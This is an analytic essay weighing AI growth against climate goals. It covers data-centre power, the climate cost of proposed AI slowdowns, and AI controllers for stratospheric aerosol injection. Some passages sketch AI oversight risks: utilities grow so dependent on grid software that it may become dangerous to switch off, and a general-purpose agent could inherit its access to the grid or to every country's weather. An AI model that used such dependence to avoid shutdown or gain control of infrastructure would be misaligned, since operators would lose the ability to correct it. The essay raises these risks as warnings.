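AI's growth can also drive the growth of clean power. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) attributes the record growth of American clean power partly to demand from data centres and partly to tax credits. If a solar farm exists because of Meta's contract, it is a result of AI's growth, and climate policy accounts only for what the tax credit added.

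AI accounts for a small part of the growth in global electricity use. According to the IEA, global consumption rose by about 830 TWh in 2025. AI data centres, whose use grew by 50%, accounted for nearly 60 TWh of that increase, or about 7%. The share is certainly higher where data centres cluster.

### What a gigawatt adds

A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other server parts. Each chip therefore needs about 2,500 watts, so one gigawatt supports about 400,000 chips. Epoch AI says the roughly 20 million chips sold by late 2025 need 30 GW, which works out to about 670,000 chips per gigawatt. That figure is higher because many older chips draw less power,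 so 400,000 is the better estimate for new data centres.

Suppose a climate programme adds plants and power lines that deliver 10 GW on average, about a seventh of what the world's new solar panels add in a year. Suppose also that 20% of this power reaches AI data centres, and that their owners would have found three-quarters of that 20% elsewhere. Only a quarter of it is then additional:

10 GW × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.5 GW

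0.5 GW × 400,000 chips per GW = 200,000 chips

The total power needs of AI data centres have roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). At that pace, they grow from 30 GW to 30.5 GW in about nine days. The table shows results for different values of the two shares. All these values are invented except the 7%, which is AI's share of the world's new electricity in 2025.

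| Share of the 10 GW that reaches AI | Part of that share that is additional | Extra chips | Growth brought forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10% | 28,000 | About 1 day |
| 20% | 25% | 200,000 | About 9 days |
| 100% | 100% | 4 million | About 5 months |

The same programme will matter less as the industry grows. Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. At that scale, half a gigawatt equals less than three days of growth.

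For a single developer, the effect could be much larger. Half a gigawatt is about 40% of what the biggest AI data centre needed in November 2026, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A company that got all of that power might overtake a rival, even if the world's total barely changed.

### From more chips to less time

More computing brings more capable AI. Larger data centres let developers run more and bigger experiments and training runs (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). In December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 training runs a month, each as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

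But a shortage of power doesn't necessarily slow research by the same proportion. A company short of computing can limit its customers' use or raise prices before it cuts research, and in early 2026 Anthropic restricted use of its models at busy hours. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a lot of other work could be cut first. A shortage may also only postpone progress. If companies store chips until they have electricity for them, they can then switch them on together.

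McAleese guesses that a year of safety research removes about a fiftieth of AI risk. If that risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, a year of research lowers it by 0.2 percentage points, so losing nine days of research would raise it by about 0.005 points. If the remaining 9.5 GW replaced average American grid power for thirty years, it would avoid about one billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. On the assumptions used for gas plants above, that would lower the chance of a climate catastrophe by about 0.0003 points.

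The programme does about fifteen times more harm than good by the break-even rule, although the rule leaves out some $190 billion of ordinary climate damage that the programme would prevent. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who shares Ord's view of AI and also supports clean power, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The programme passes easily with Fodor's estimate of AI risk, 0.05%. The calculation also assumes that all nine days come out of useful safety work, but safety researchers need chips too and would get some of the new ones. The most important assumption is the guess that a quarter of AI's share is additional. If the true figure is below about 2%, the programme passes even on Ord's numbers.

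### If companies burn gas instead

Supporters of clean power can argue that the additional part is close to zero. Without clean power, they say, AI companies will burn gas, which raises climate risk and doesn't slow AI. The evidence for this is good. Electricity is such a small part of a data centre's cost that a developer can afford almost any source, and xAI showed in Memphis how quickly gas turbines can replace a grid connection. BloombergNEF estimates that building every on-site gas plant announced in the United States would add emissions equal to 10% of what the country's power sector emitted in 2025. That is less than half the share implied by the *MIT Technology Review* count, but still large. In the example, if small engines and simple turbines supplied the 2 GW that AI would have taken from the programme, they would emit 12 to 13 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year.

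This argument is probably right for 2026. As long as chips limit AI more than power does, companies will find enough power for the chips they have and will have no use for more.

Clean power stops replacing gas if gas runs short as well. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for data centres at scale. Once companies are buying every turbine they can get, a new solar farm or power line adds to the power from gas, and nearly all the power it supplies to AI is additional. This could happen as early as 2027. In April 2026 Wei said that TSMC's supply would not meet demand until then, and if chip production does catch up while the largest turbines are still on back order, power could again become the main limit on AI.

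The argument would also fail if a government both blocked gas plants at data centres and held back clean power. That would slow AI by limiting its electricity supply, and some of the work would move abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but limits on American grids and permits are tightening while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Epoch AI expects the computing power of OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to grow eightfold between December 2026 and the start of 2028.

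Even where withholding power would work, it is a wasteful way to slow AI. In the example, a government would have to give up 10 GW of clean power to deny AI 0.5 GW. Limiting chips or large training runs would do far less harm to the climate.

### Climate programmes that buy AI

Some climate programmes promote AI directly, by paying energy companies to use it or requiring them to. The IEA found that less than half of the world's energy demand is in places with policies to promote AI in the energy sector. Typical tools monitor transformers for signs of failure, or calculate how much current a power line can safely carry in the day's weather, so that operators can send more power through existing lines.

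Tools like these do little for frontier AI. Ostrovsky notes that many of the possible energy savings would come from traditional machine learning, a different kind of AI from the language models behind chatbots. Nobody can turn a program trained on the temperatures of electrical transformers into a system that writes software or plans an attack. Utilities have also been slow to buy them. In the IEA's survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier.

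A programme that pays for general-purpose systems is different, because some of the money goes to the companies building the most capable AI, and their systems get practice at difficult work. This would happen if a government funded AI agents to plan power lines, or frontier models to search for new battery materials. The sums would probably be small beside the $400 billion that five technology companies invested in 2025. One way to tell the two kinds of programme apart is to ask whether the product would be useful outside the energy sector. An agent that can operate any control-room software would be useful almost anywhere, unlike a tool for rating power lines.

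Narrow tools can still create new dangers on the grid. The IEA warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier and more powerful while a more digital energy system gives attackers more targets. Grid operators must keep supply and demand balanced at every moment. When software only recommends actions, a person has a chance to notice a mistake, but software that acts by itself can upset that balance by opening a switch or ordering thousands of batteries to discharge before anyone reacts. An attacker might take control of the software or feed it false sensor readings that lead it to make a harmful decision. If many utilities use the same product, one flaw exposes all of them. Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which hackers attack power grids through household devices, relies on a similar weakness.

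Dependence builds up more slowly. As software takes over routine decisions, staff get less practice at running the grid by hand, and after some years it may be dangerous to switch the software off. This matters for AI risk because being able to shut down a misbehaving system is one of the most basic safeguards. A line-rating program is not going to escape human control, but a utility that has connected one to its switches may later replace it with a general-purpose agent. The agent would then have the same access to the grid, and few people would be left who could manage without it.

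## What an AI slowdown would cost climate work

An AI slowdown can delay tools that cut emissions, and the length of the delay depends on the kind of AI that climate work needs. Most slowdown proposals target frontier AI, but most of the AI that now helps to cut emissions is far smaller and simpler.

### Three kinds of AI in climate work

Narrow models do a single job on modest hardware. Some forecast the weather, some control heating in buildings or help to balance power grids, and some are emulators, which imitate slower climate simulations. Without good wind forecasts, grid operators have to keep fossil-fuel plants running in reserve and sometimes have to turn wind farms down. In Chile, an AI forecasting model is up to 15% more accurate than the previous industry standard, and the grid now uses more wind power and wastes less of it, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*.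 In eight European countries, software adjusts 1.5 million heating, ventilation and air-conditioning devices in 250,000 buildings as market conditions change. Together these devices can lower demand by 2 GW when power is scarce.

Specialised scientific models help researchers search for new materials, among other things. Chemists looking for a better battery material normally calculate each candidate's properties from the physics of its electrons, which can take years for a large set. At an American laboratory, an AI model predicted these properties 1,500 times faster and shortened the search to a few days. One of its candidates might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%, though it is still far from being manufactured. Researchers also use AI to help develop nuclear fusion, but no fusion plant supplies a grid yet, so this work has not avoided any emissions.

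Frontier AI could go further and carry out whole research projects, from choosing the question to analysing the results. So far, it has most clearly sped up research on AI itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Amodei runs Anthropic and can see this happening there.

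Results for the climate are much harder to find. In a February 2026 report on the industry's climate claims, Joshi, who also reviewed the industry's gas plants, found no case in which a consumer system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to substantial and verifiable emission cuts, according to Friends of the Earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). This is weak evidence about what frontier AI could do for climate science now, because consumer chatbots are not research agents and the models have improved a great deal since February. But it suggests that a slowdown would mostly put future benefits at risk.

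The three kinds of AI also differ enormously in size. According to the IEA, models for a single scientific or industrial field typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models. Developers of these smaller models do borrow ideas from frontier models. For example, the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, has improved predictions of how a material will behave. A slowdown at the frontier could therefore delay some inventions that these developers would have adopted, although everyone could keep using existing designs.

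### How much carbon AI could save

The IEA's main estimate, published in 2025, is that industry, transport and buildings would avoid 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035 if they widely adopted existing AI tools. This is four times the emissions the IEA then expected from data centres that year in its main projection. It is also about 5% of emissions from energy, which the agency considers far less than is needed to address climate change, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

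The estimate leaves out any breakthroughs AI may bring. It assumes that people overcome many, but not all, of the barriers to using these tools. For example, the calculation allows for regions that lack digital infrastructure, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. The agency also warned that nothing currently ensures such wide adoption, and that changes in behaviour could cancel the savings. If people switch from trains and buses to self-driving cars, for instance, better route planning will not make up for the extra traffic.

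In 2026 the IEA estimated that AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about as much as Indonesia uses now and 3% of the world's consumption. In the same report, it estimated that if AI makes economies grow faster, the extra activity could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The growth could therefore roughly cancel out the savings.

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger estimate, that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035 in just three sectors. It compares this with emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from all data centres. Most of the data-centre range is well above the IEA's projection, partly because in two of the paper's three scenarios data centres use more electricity than the IEA expects even if AI spreads faster. The last column of the table applies the sorting above to the paper's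 figures.

| Sector | Emissions avoided in 2035 (billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | What AI does | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Gets more usable electricity from solar and wind farms | Narrow |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Finds tastier and cheaper substitutes, and encourages people to buy them | Mostly specialised |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | Helps people share vehicles; finds cheaper batteries | Narrow and specialised |

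To get these numbers, Stern and colleagues rated clean technologies on how affordable, attractive and accessible they are, scoring each quality on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green. That gives 125 possible combinations. They matched each combination to a market share, using the S-shaped curves that similar technologies followed as they spread in the past. Then they judged how AI would change the ratings by 2035 and read off the new market share.

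The results depend heavily on those judgements. In the most ambitious case, meat and dairy substitutes take 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI, because AI is assumed to make them as cheap as the originals in every category. This change accounts for more than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes. The power figure is based on the assumption that AI raises the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. That looks high for solar panels, since software can't increase the hours of sunshine and can mainly help grids waste less power.

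Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, and outsiders can't easily check their estimate because Systemiq, the firm where six of the eight authors work, holds the data. Still, their estimate does not contradict the IEA's. The IEA's 1,400 million tonnes covers industry, transport and buildings, so the two overlap mainly in cars.

Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates on similar grounds. Microsoft and Google, which both sell AI, each co-produced one of these. Microsoft and PwC estimated possible emissions savings of 1 to 2.5 billion tonnes by 2030, and Google and BCG estimated 2.6 to 5.3 billion.

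In his report, Joshi examined 154 statements that AI would benefit the climate and called 74% of them unproven, according to Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). AlgorithmWatch reports that only 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited nothing. "Unproven" therefore seems to mean that a statement cited no academic research, and some of those statements may well be true. Joshi makes a stronger argument that most of the claimed benefits come from older, low-energy kinds of AI, while companies use those benefits to defend the growth of generative AI, which causes most of the new electricity demand. This also weakens the climate case against a slowdown, because a company can stop training larger chatbots and keep using AI to forecast wind.

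### Slow uptake

The savings depend on people using the tools, and so far few do. The IEA found in 2026 that most successes were individual projects and hardly any had spread across a whole energy system. If adoption reached only a quarter of the level the IEA assumed in 2025, the savings in 2035 would be about 350 million tonnes, just enough to offset the emissions it now expects from data centres.

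Many of the obstacles have little to do with how capable the software is. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, so developers often can't get the records they need to train a model. Only about 43% of electricity meters and 10% to 15% of gas meters are smart meters, which record use automatically. In many countries, regulators let a utility earn a fixed return on the money it invests in equipment. This means the utility profits from building a new power line but not from buying cheap software that would make the line unnecessary.

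Over the next several years, adopting existing AI faster would probably help the climate more than speeding up the development of new AI. Energy companies mention a lack of digital skills more than any other obstacle. Frontier AI might help with this, since a utility without programmers could ask an AI agent to write and maintain its forecasting software. But existing agents can already do much of this work, and they would remain available during a slowdown. More capable agents also would not install smart meters or change how regulators pay utilities.

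### The delay calculation

A slowdown raises emissions if it delays more abatement (emission cuts) than it saves in data-centre emissions. Let *A* be the abatement from AI each year once the tools are in full use, *f* the share of it that is impossible without the delayed AI, *D* the length of the delay in years, and *E* the data-centre emissions avoided each year. Then

extra emissions = D × (f × A − E)

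The formula uses the full yearly abatement even though tools spread gradually. Suppose a tool would have reached its full abatement of 100 million tonnes a year in 2035, but every stage of its spread is delayed by two years. By 2037, the world has lost 200 million tonnes of abatement in total, whatever the pace of the spread.

The slowdown raises emissions if *f* is larger than

break-even share = E ÷ A

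The length of the delay cancels out. It affects how large the gain or loss is, but not which of the two it is.

*E* is probably small. If AI data centres keep the share of data-centre electricity projected for 2030, a little over half, they will account for about 190 million of the 350 million tonnes from all data centres in 2035. A slowdown would affect only the computing used to build more capable models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a frontier company that uses 64% of its compute for this research, but Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing is not for frontier AI. If a fifth of the 190 million tonnes comes from such research, halting it completely would avoid about 40 million tonnes a year. But while chips are scarce, companies would probably use the idle ones to serve more customers, and the halt would then avoid almost nothing.

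The table shows the share of AI's abatement that would have to depend on the delayed AI for a slowdown to raise emissions.

| Yearly abatement from AI | *E* = 0 | *E* = 40 million tonnes | *E* = 190 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 million tonnes (IEA) | 0% | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| 3,200 million tonnes (Stern and colleagues, low) | 0% | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 5,400 million tonnes (Stern and colleagues, high) | 0% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

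These thresholds are low, but the actual share is close to zero in both estimates. The IEA counts only tools that already exist, and Stern and colleagues consider AI in its current form. Neither estimate depends on models more capable than those companies already sell. On this evidence, a slowdown limited to frontier AI would leave emissions about the same or slightly lower.

A slowdown would do more harm to the climate if it also stopped specialised scientific models. In the estimate by Stern and colleagues, new proteins and batteries account for roughly a third of the emissions cuts in the low case and three-fifths in the high case. Each year of delay would then add about 1.1 to 3.2 billion tonnes of emissions, which would warm the planet by 0.0005 °C to 0.0014 °C if all of it were CO2. These figures are upper limits, because some of the switch away from meat would come from persuading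 shoppers rather than from new proteins. Even so, a careless definition of which models to restrict could do far more harm to the climate than the loss of frontier AI.

The formula omits two effects. AI also helps people cope with warming, for example through flood warnings, and these benefits are not measured in tonnes. But a slowdown might also postpone some of the economic growth that AI brings, along with its emissions. If that growth raised world energy demand by 1% to 4% and the extra energy were as dirty as today's, emissions would rise by about 350 to 1,400 million tonnes a year. Postponing even a tenth of this increase would avoid at least about as many emissions as a complete halt to frontier research would avoid in data centres.

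### How slowdown proposals treat climate models

By late 2026, politicians, researchers and company leaders had proposed several kinds of slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest in September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

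Other proposals limit AI capability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. They think a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of compute that AI companies spend on making AI more capable. Each company would log what its chips do, sort the work into categories, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI builds better AI, by about a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

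Amodei rejects a pause but, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asks for laws that include speed limits on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on the next one, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

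| Design | Effect on climate models | Electricity saved in data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and pause (Sanders and Casar) | Depends on how the new department defines "advanced" AI | Some, unless companies use the chips for customers |
| Capability threshold (Lifland and colleagues) | None, if the threshold measures general ability | Some, once models reach the threshold |
| Cap on compute for capability research (Larsen and Dean) | None outside AI companies; inside them, depends on how auditors classify the work | Almost none |
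| Waiting period (Amodei) | None | Almost none |
| Halt on large training runs, with an exemption for scientific models | None for models that qualify | Some, unless companies use the chips for customers |

The Sanders and Casar bill's effect on climate work depends heavily on the meaning of "advanced". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A weather model that beats every human forecaster falls outside that definition because it can only forecast weather. But Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill gives no such definition of "advanced" for the temporary pause and no exemption for scientific models. If officials defined the word as better than people at any important task, they would accidentally stop a lot of climate work. A limit based on training compute would avoid this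 for nearly all climate models because they are so small.

Larsen and Dean's cap could help climate researchers. In their example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so a utility or a university could buy more AI at a lower price. But the cap could restrict some climate work inside AI companies, because Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it has other benefits. If a team at an AI company invented a better way to train materials models, the cap might apply to its work because the same method would improve chatbots.

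An exemption could remove most of these problems, but it would have to depend on what a model can do, not on its developer's stated purpose. Otherwise a company could avoid the slowdown by calling a general-purpose system a climate project. A safer rule would exempt models that use little compute and are trained only on data about one subject, such as weather records or crystal structures. A frontier agent that runs a battery laboratory would still fall under the slowdown, which is reasonable because the same agent could run other kinds of laboratory.

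### Would very capable AI solve climate change?

The delay calculation assumes that AI will be used more widely but will do roughly what it does now. Some people expect it to do much more. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia suggested in an October 2026 interview that AI might offer a solution to the climate crisis. If so, a slowdown that looks harmless in the table could set climate work back a long way.

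Some good evidence supports this argument. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emission cuts needed for net zero by 2050 have to come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. Developing them often means searching an enormous number of possible designs. For example, perovskites are a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper, and scientists have made less than 0.01% of the possible ones. AI is good at such searches, and by the IEA's figures it has already sped up the discovery of protein structures by a factor of 45,000. A system that was better than people at every part of research might also speed up work on batteries, fusion and the removal of CO2 from the air.

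One reply is that AI's help will come too late. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls the expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the near future baseless, because nobody can say exactly how to build it and unknown bottlenecks may stand in the way. The paper adds that the race to build AGI could hasten catastrophic climate change. Neither claim is convincing. Developers have often made AI more capable without knowing in advance how, and Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development is evidence that they may do so again soon. As for the race, data centres would add less than 0.005 °C of warming over ten years even under the highest forecasts.

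The timing objection is much stronger when applied to what happens after an invention. According to the IEA, energy technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took over 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach a mass market. Suppose AI invents an ideal power source in 2028 and cuts the 30 years to one. If reaching a mass market still takes another 20 years, that happens in 2049. At today's rate of emissions, the world would warm by about another 0.4 °C in the meantime.

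Most of those 20 years go into physical construction. People have to build factories, mine raw materials, connect plants to the grid and replace equipment that still works. Solar power, one of the fastest-growing energy sources ever, took 14 years to grow from 30 TWh a year to about 2,000, only around 7% of the world's electricity. The IEA thinks robots could transform the manufacture of solar panels and batteries, and a defender of the argument can answer that capable AI would design robots to do the building. But people would first have to build those robots and the factories that make them.

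Politics could cause even longer delays. Jacobin argues that technological progress may not change political relations quickly enough to avoid catastrophic warming, and that AI would have to come under public control to solve the problem. The second claim goes further than the evidence, but Stern and colleagues, who are optimistic about AI, give some support to the first. They expect AI to have almost no effect on how many people choose solar and wind power, because these are already cheap and attractive. Better solar panels may not persuade a government that still protects its coal plants. But falling prices did a great deal to spread solar power, and governments need less political courage to replace coal when the alternative is cheap enough.

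All these replies could be wrong. Suppose, then, that a safe superintelligence would end all the world's CO2 emissions on the day it arrived. Each year of delay would add a year of emissions, or 43.3 billion tonnes. Those emissions would cause about 0.02 °C of warming and, at $190 a tonne, about $8 trillion of damage. If the system could also remove CO2 from the air, each year of delay would also postpone the resulting cooling by a year. Some losses, such as extinct species, would be permanent.

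This is a very large cost, but the delay would raise the chance of a climate catastrophe only slightly. If that chance is 2% and grows in proportion to warming, a year's delay adds about 0.014 percentage points. If a year of safety research removes a fiftieth of AI risk, as McAleese guesses, it would lower Ord's 10% estimate of that risk by 0.2 points. The slowdown would pass the break-even test for anyone who puts AI risk above about 0.7%, even though the calculation assumes AI would end all emissions overnight. It would fail for Fodor, whose estimate is 0.05%, and it could fail for people with higher estimates if they also count the $8 trillion of ordinary damage. They would then have to decide how much a small reduction in extinction risk is worth, and how likely a superintelligence built a year earlier would be to be safe enough to help the climate.

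## AI in solar geoengineering

Even an ideal power source would take decades to replace fossil fuels, but solar geoengineering would act much faster. The leading method, stratospheric aerosol injection, could start to lower the global temperature within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection. Researchers already use AI to plan it in simulations, and some have suggested that AI could help run it.

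### How the spraying would work

Major volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Aircraft could imitate this by spraying sulphur dioxide or another reflective material at a height of about 20 km. They would have to keep spraying, because half of the particles fall out in about eight months.

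Where planes spray matters as well as how much. If they sprayed only in the north, the northern hemisphere would cool more than the southern, and the belt of tropical rain that feeds the monsoons would shift. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) therefore describes a scheme that tracks the average temperature and the differences in temperature between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. Planes would control all three by spraying at four latitudes, 15° and 30° north and south of the equator.

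Instruments measure the temperatures, a program compares them with a goal, and the operators change how much the planes spray at each latitude. Then the cycle repeats. A simple rule for the program is

spraying = a × present gap + b × sum of past gaps

The gap is how far the temperature is above the goal, and *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. If the goal is 1.5 °C of warming and instruments measure 1.7 °C, the gap is 0.2 °C. The first term responds to the gap at once. The second keeps growing until the gap closes, so the spraying can't settle at a level that is slightly too low. Cruise control in a car works similarly. The calculation needs no AI, and an official could check it with a pocket calculator.

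Cavraro favours such a loop because it tolerates mistakes in the climate model. If the model overestimates how much a tonne of sulphur cools the Earth, operators following a fixed plan would spray too little for decades. With a loop, temperature measurements would show that the world is still too warm, and the planes would spray more. But the loop corrects only what someone measures and includes in its goal. It is also slow, because operators may need several years to tell a real trend from natural variation.

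### What AI would add

Planners would like to try thousands of spraying strategies before choosing one. Conventional climate models are too slow for this, but emulators are fast enough. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (Irvin, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an emulator whose largest version was trained on more than 33,000 simulated years from ten climate models, including 39 experiments with aerosol injection. Smaller versions produce ten years of annual climate maps in three to six seconds, whereas a leading earlier emulator took nearly three hours to simulate ten years.

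In a harder test, Irvin and colleagues used a British climate model and left its injection experiments out of the training data. The emulator closely matched the model's average temperature and rainfall for most of the century but did worse at the start. The emulator's typical error was about 30% larger than for an ordinary emissions scenario in the same model. That is a good result for an unfamiliar case, but hardly accurate enough to determine whether a particular country will lose its rain.

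AI can also search for the strategy itself. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually learns which actions score well. Once per simulated year, the program would choose how much to spray in each of 73 bands of latitude. With ten possible amounts per band, it would have 10^73 combinations to choose from. The suggested score was

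score = − (largest value anywhere on Earth of: c × change in rainfall + d × change in temperature)

Both changes are measured from the pre-industrial average, and departures in either direction count. The score depends only on the worst-affected place, so it resembles the maximin rule. The numbers *c* and *d* set how much lost rain is as bad as a degree of heat, so choosing them is a political decision, even if it looks technical.

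Such a program learns from many trials, but the climate model Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold chose takes about 15 hours to simulate one year, so a single ten-year trial would take about six days. They planned to train an emulator that could produce results in milliseconds and then check the finished strategies in the full model. They published the plan and some preliminary simulations, but no trained controller. By 2025, Heng Quan and colleagues had published strategies based on reinforcement learning.

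### The 2026 study

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) used calculus instead of trial and error in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*. A differentiable climate model can work backwards from a result to calculate how much each input contributed to it. Developers train neural networks with the same technique. One backward pass shows how to adjust every input at once, whereas an older method that Dubey and colleagues tried for comparison needed 288 separate two-year simulations to map the effects of only five inputs.

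They began by making the simulated oceans 4 °C warmer everywhere. The program could then cool the sea surface in five bands, centred on the equator and on 20° and 45° north and south. Its task was to make the following number as small as possible:

(average temperature error over land)² + 0.5 × (variance of the error from place to place) + small penalties

The penalties discourage very strong cooling and sudden changes. Every eight simulated days, the program improved the five amounts of cooling over 15 rounds of adjustment, then applied them. It worked in short steps because weather is chaotic. The backward calculation gives nearly the right direction for adjustments up to about 14 days ahead, but by 28 days tiny differences in the weather have made it almost useless.

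The simulated land approached its normal temperature within ten weeks and stayed close to it for two years. The strategy removed an average of 92.3% of the warming over land across ten runs. Rainfall and evaporation also returned nearly to normal, although the program had no instructions about either.

Dubey and colleagues found that the same strategy worked less well in two other models, NeuralGCM and LUCIE, both AI-based. In NeuralGCM it corrected temperature almost as well as in the original model, but it reduced the typical rainfall error by only about 30%. In LUCIE both corrections were modest. The strategy still beat uniform cooling in every model. Its claimed robustness therefore holds for temperature in two of the three models, but much less for rain, which governments are more likely to quarrel about.

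Dubey and colleagues call their work an algorithmic demonstration. The program cooled the sea directly, which no aircraft can do, and the simulation contained no particles, no ocean that responds to the cooling, and no limits on where planes can fly. One of their results also weakens the case for putting AI in charge. Holding the average pattern of cooling constant worked as well as changing the pattern every eight days. The benefit came from choosing good locations, which people can do years in advance.

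A real programme would face surprises that this simulation left out. After a large volcanic eruption, for example, operators might have to reduce spraying within weeks, and perhaps increase it in the opposite hemisphere. An AI controller might respond faster than a committee. AI might also help find better particles, such as the engineered ones Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold mention, which sunlight would hold aloft. AI could search for such materials as it does for battery materials, but this is still a suggestion.

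None of these methods has been used to control a real release of particles. As of April 2024, scientists had carried out no field experiments on stratospheric aerosol injection, according to Harvard Magazine (2024), and Harvard had recently suspended a related project called SCoPEx. The emulators are therefore trained on climate models whose treatment of injection nobody has checked against a deliberate test, although volcanic eruptions provide a partial check.

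### How the software could fail

A program can meet its goal perfectly and still do harm if the goal is badly chosen. Dubey and colleagues showed this by deleting the second term of their formula, so that only the average temperature over land counted. If half the land is 2 °C too hot and the other half 2 °C too cold, the average error is zero. The program removed 93.2% of the warming, slightly more than before, but put a third of its cooling on the equator and dried out the tropical rain belt. The fuller goal required about 10% more cooling but made the error in equatorial rainfall almost ten times smaller. Such a mistake raises climate risk, and also the risk of war if the country that loses its rain blames the country that wrote the goal, but it doesn't make AI itself more dangerous. Researchers can easily catch it in a simulation by checking quantities that the goal leaves out.

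Emulator failures are harder to notice, because an emulator's answers look equally plausible inside and outside the range of its training data. LUCIE learned from records of past weather, which include no period with oceans 4 °C warmer. When tested with oceans that warm, it warmed the land by only 1.8 °C, compared with 3.8 °C and 3.9 °C in the other two models. When Dubey and colleagues used the program to design a strategy inside LUCIE, the strategy cooled the ocean least at 45° north, where the strategies from the other models cooled it most. They think this may be because LUCIE's training data lacked such conditions.

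Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, found a related fault. Extra CO2 heats the air slightly everywhere at once. Ordinary weather causes larger changes, but never over the whole globe at once, and an emulator trained on it predicted the wrong change in rainfall. When they rebuilt the emulator to predict rain only from the air nearby, it gave the right answer with the same training data. They want emulators to pass tests against physics-based models before developers use them to study climate change. Their experiment concerned CO2, but aerosols would also act over most of the planet, by dimming sunlight, so the warning very likely applies to solar geoengineering too. An emulator that fails unnoticed raises climate risk, and fixing it costs little compared with a fleet of aircraft.

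A harder problem arises when operators can't check their own system. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, warn that an AI controller could be a "black box" that generalizes wrongly from incomplete data. If the controller is a narrow AI, this is again mainly a climate risk. As with a power grid, it could become an AI risk if operators later replaced the controller with a general-purpose agent, which would then influence every country's weather.

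Tang and Kemp also expect cyberattacks. They cite the American fuel pipeline whose operator paid a ransom of about $5 million in 2021, and a disgruntled former employee's attack on the control system at Maroochy, Australia, in 2000. AI already helps attackers, but temperatures respond slowly, which gives some protection. Stopping the planes for a week would hardly change the temperature. Falsified measurements would be worse, because the operators might spray the wrong amount for years. In either case, the greater danger may be war, since a government could mistake a criminal's attack for a rival's, or blame a natural drought on tampering.

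Finally, AI makes planning easier for a country that wants to act alone. Irvin and colleagues have published their code and data, and a smaller version of their emulator runs on a single graphics card. But the main obstacle is still building and protecting the aircraft. False confidence is a more realistic danger. Climate models disagree about whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions, so a government can choose a model in which its neighbours do well and show them the resulting map. This adds to the risk of war, although the neighbours can use the same tools to check the claim.

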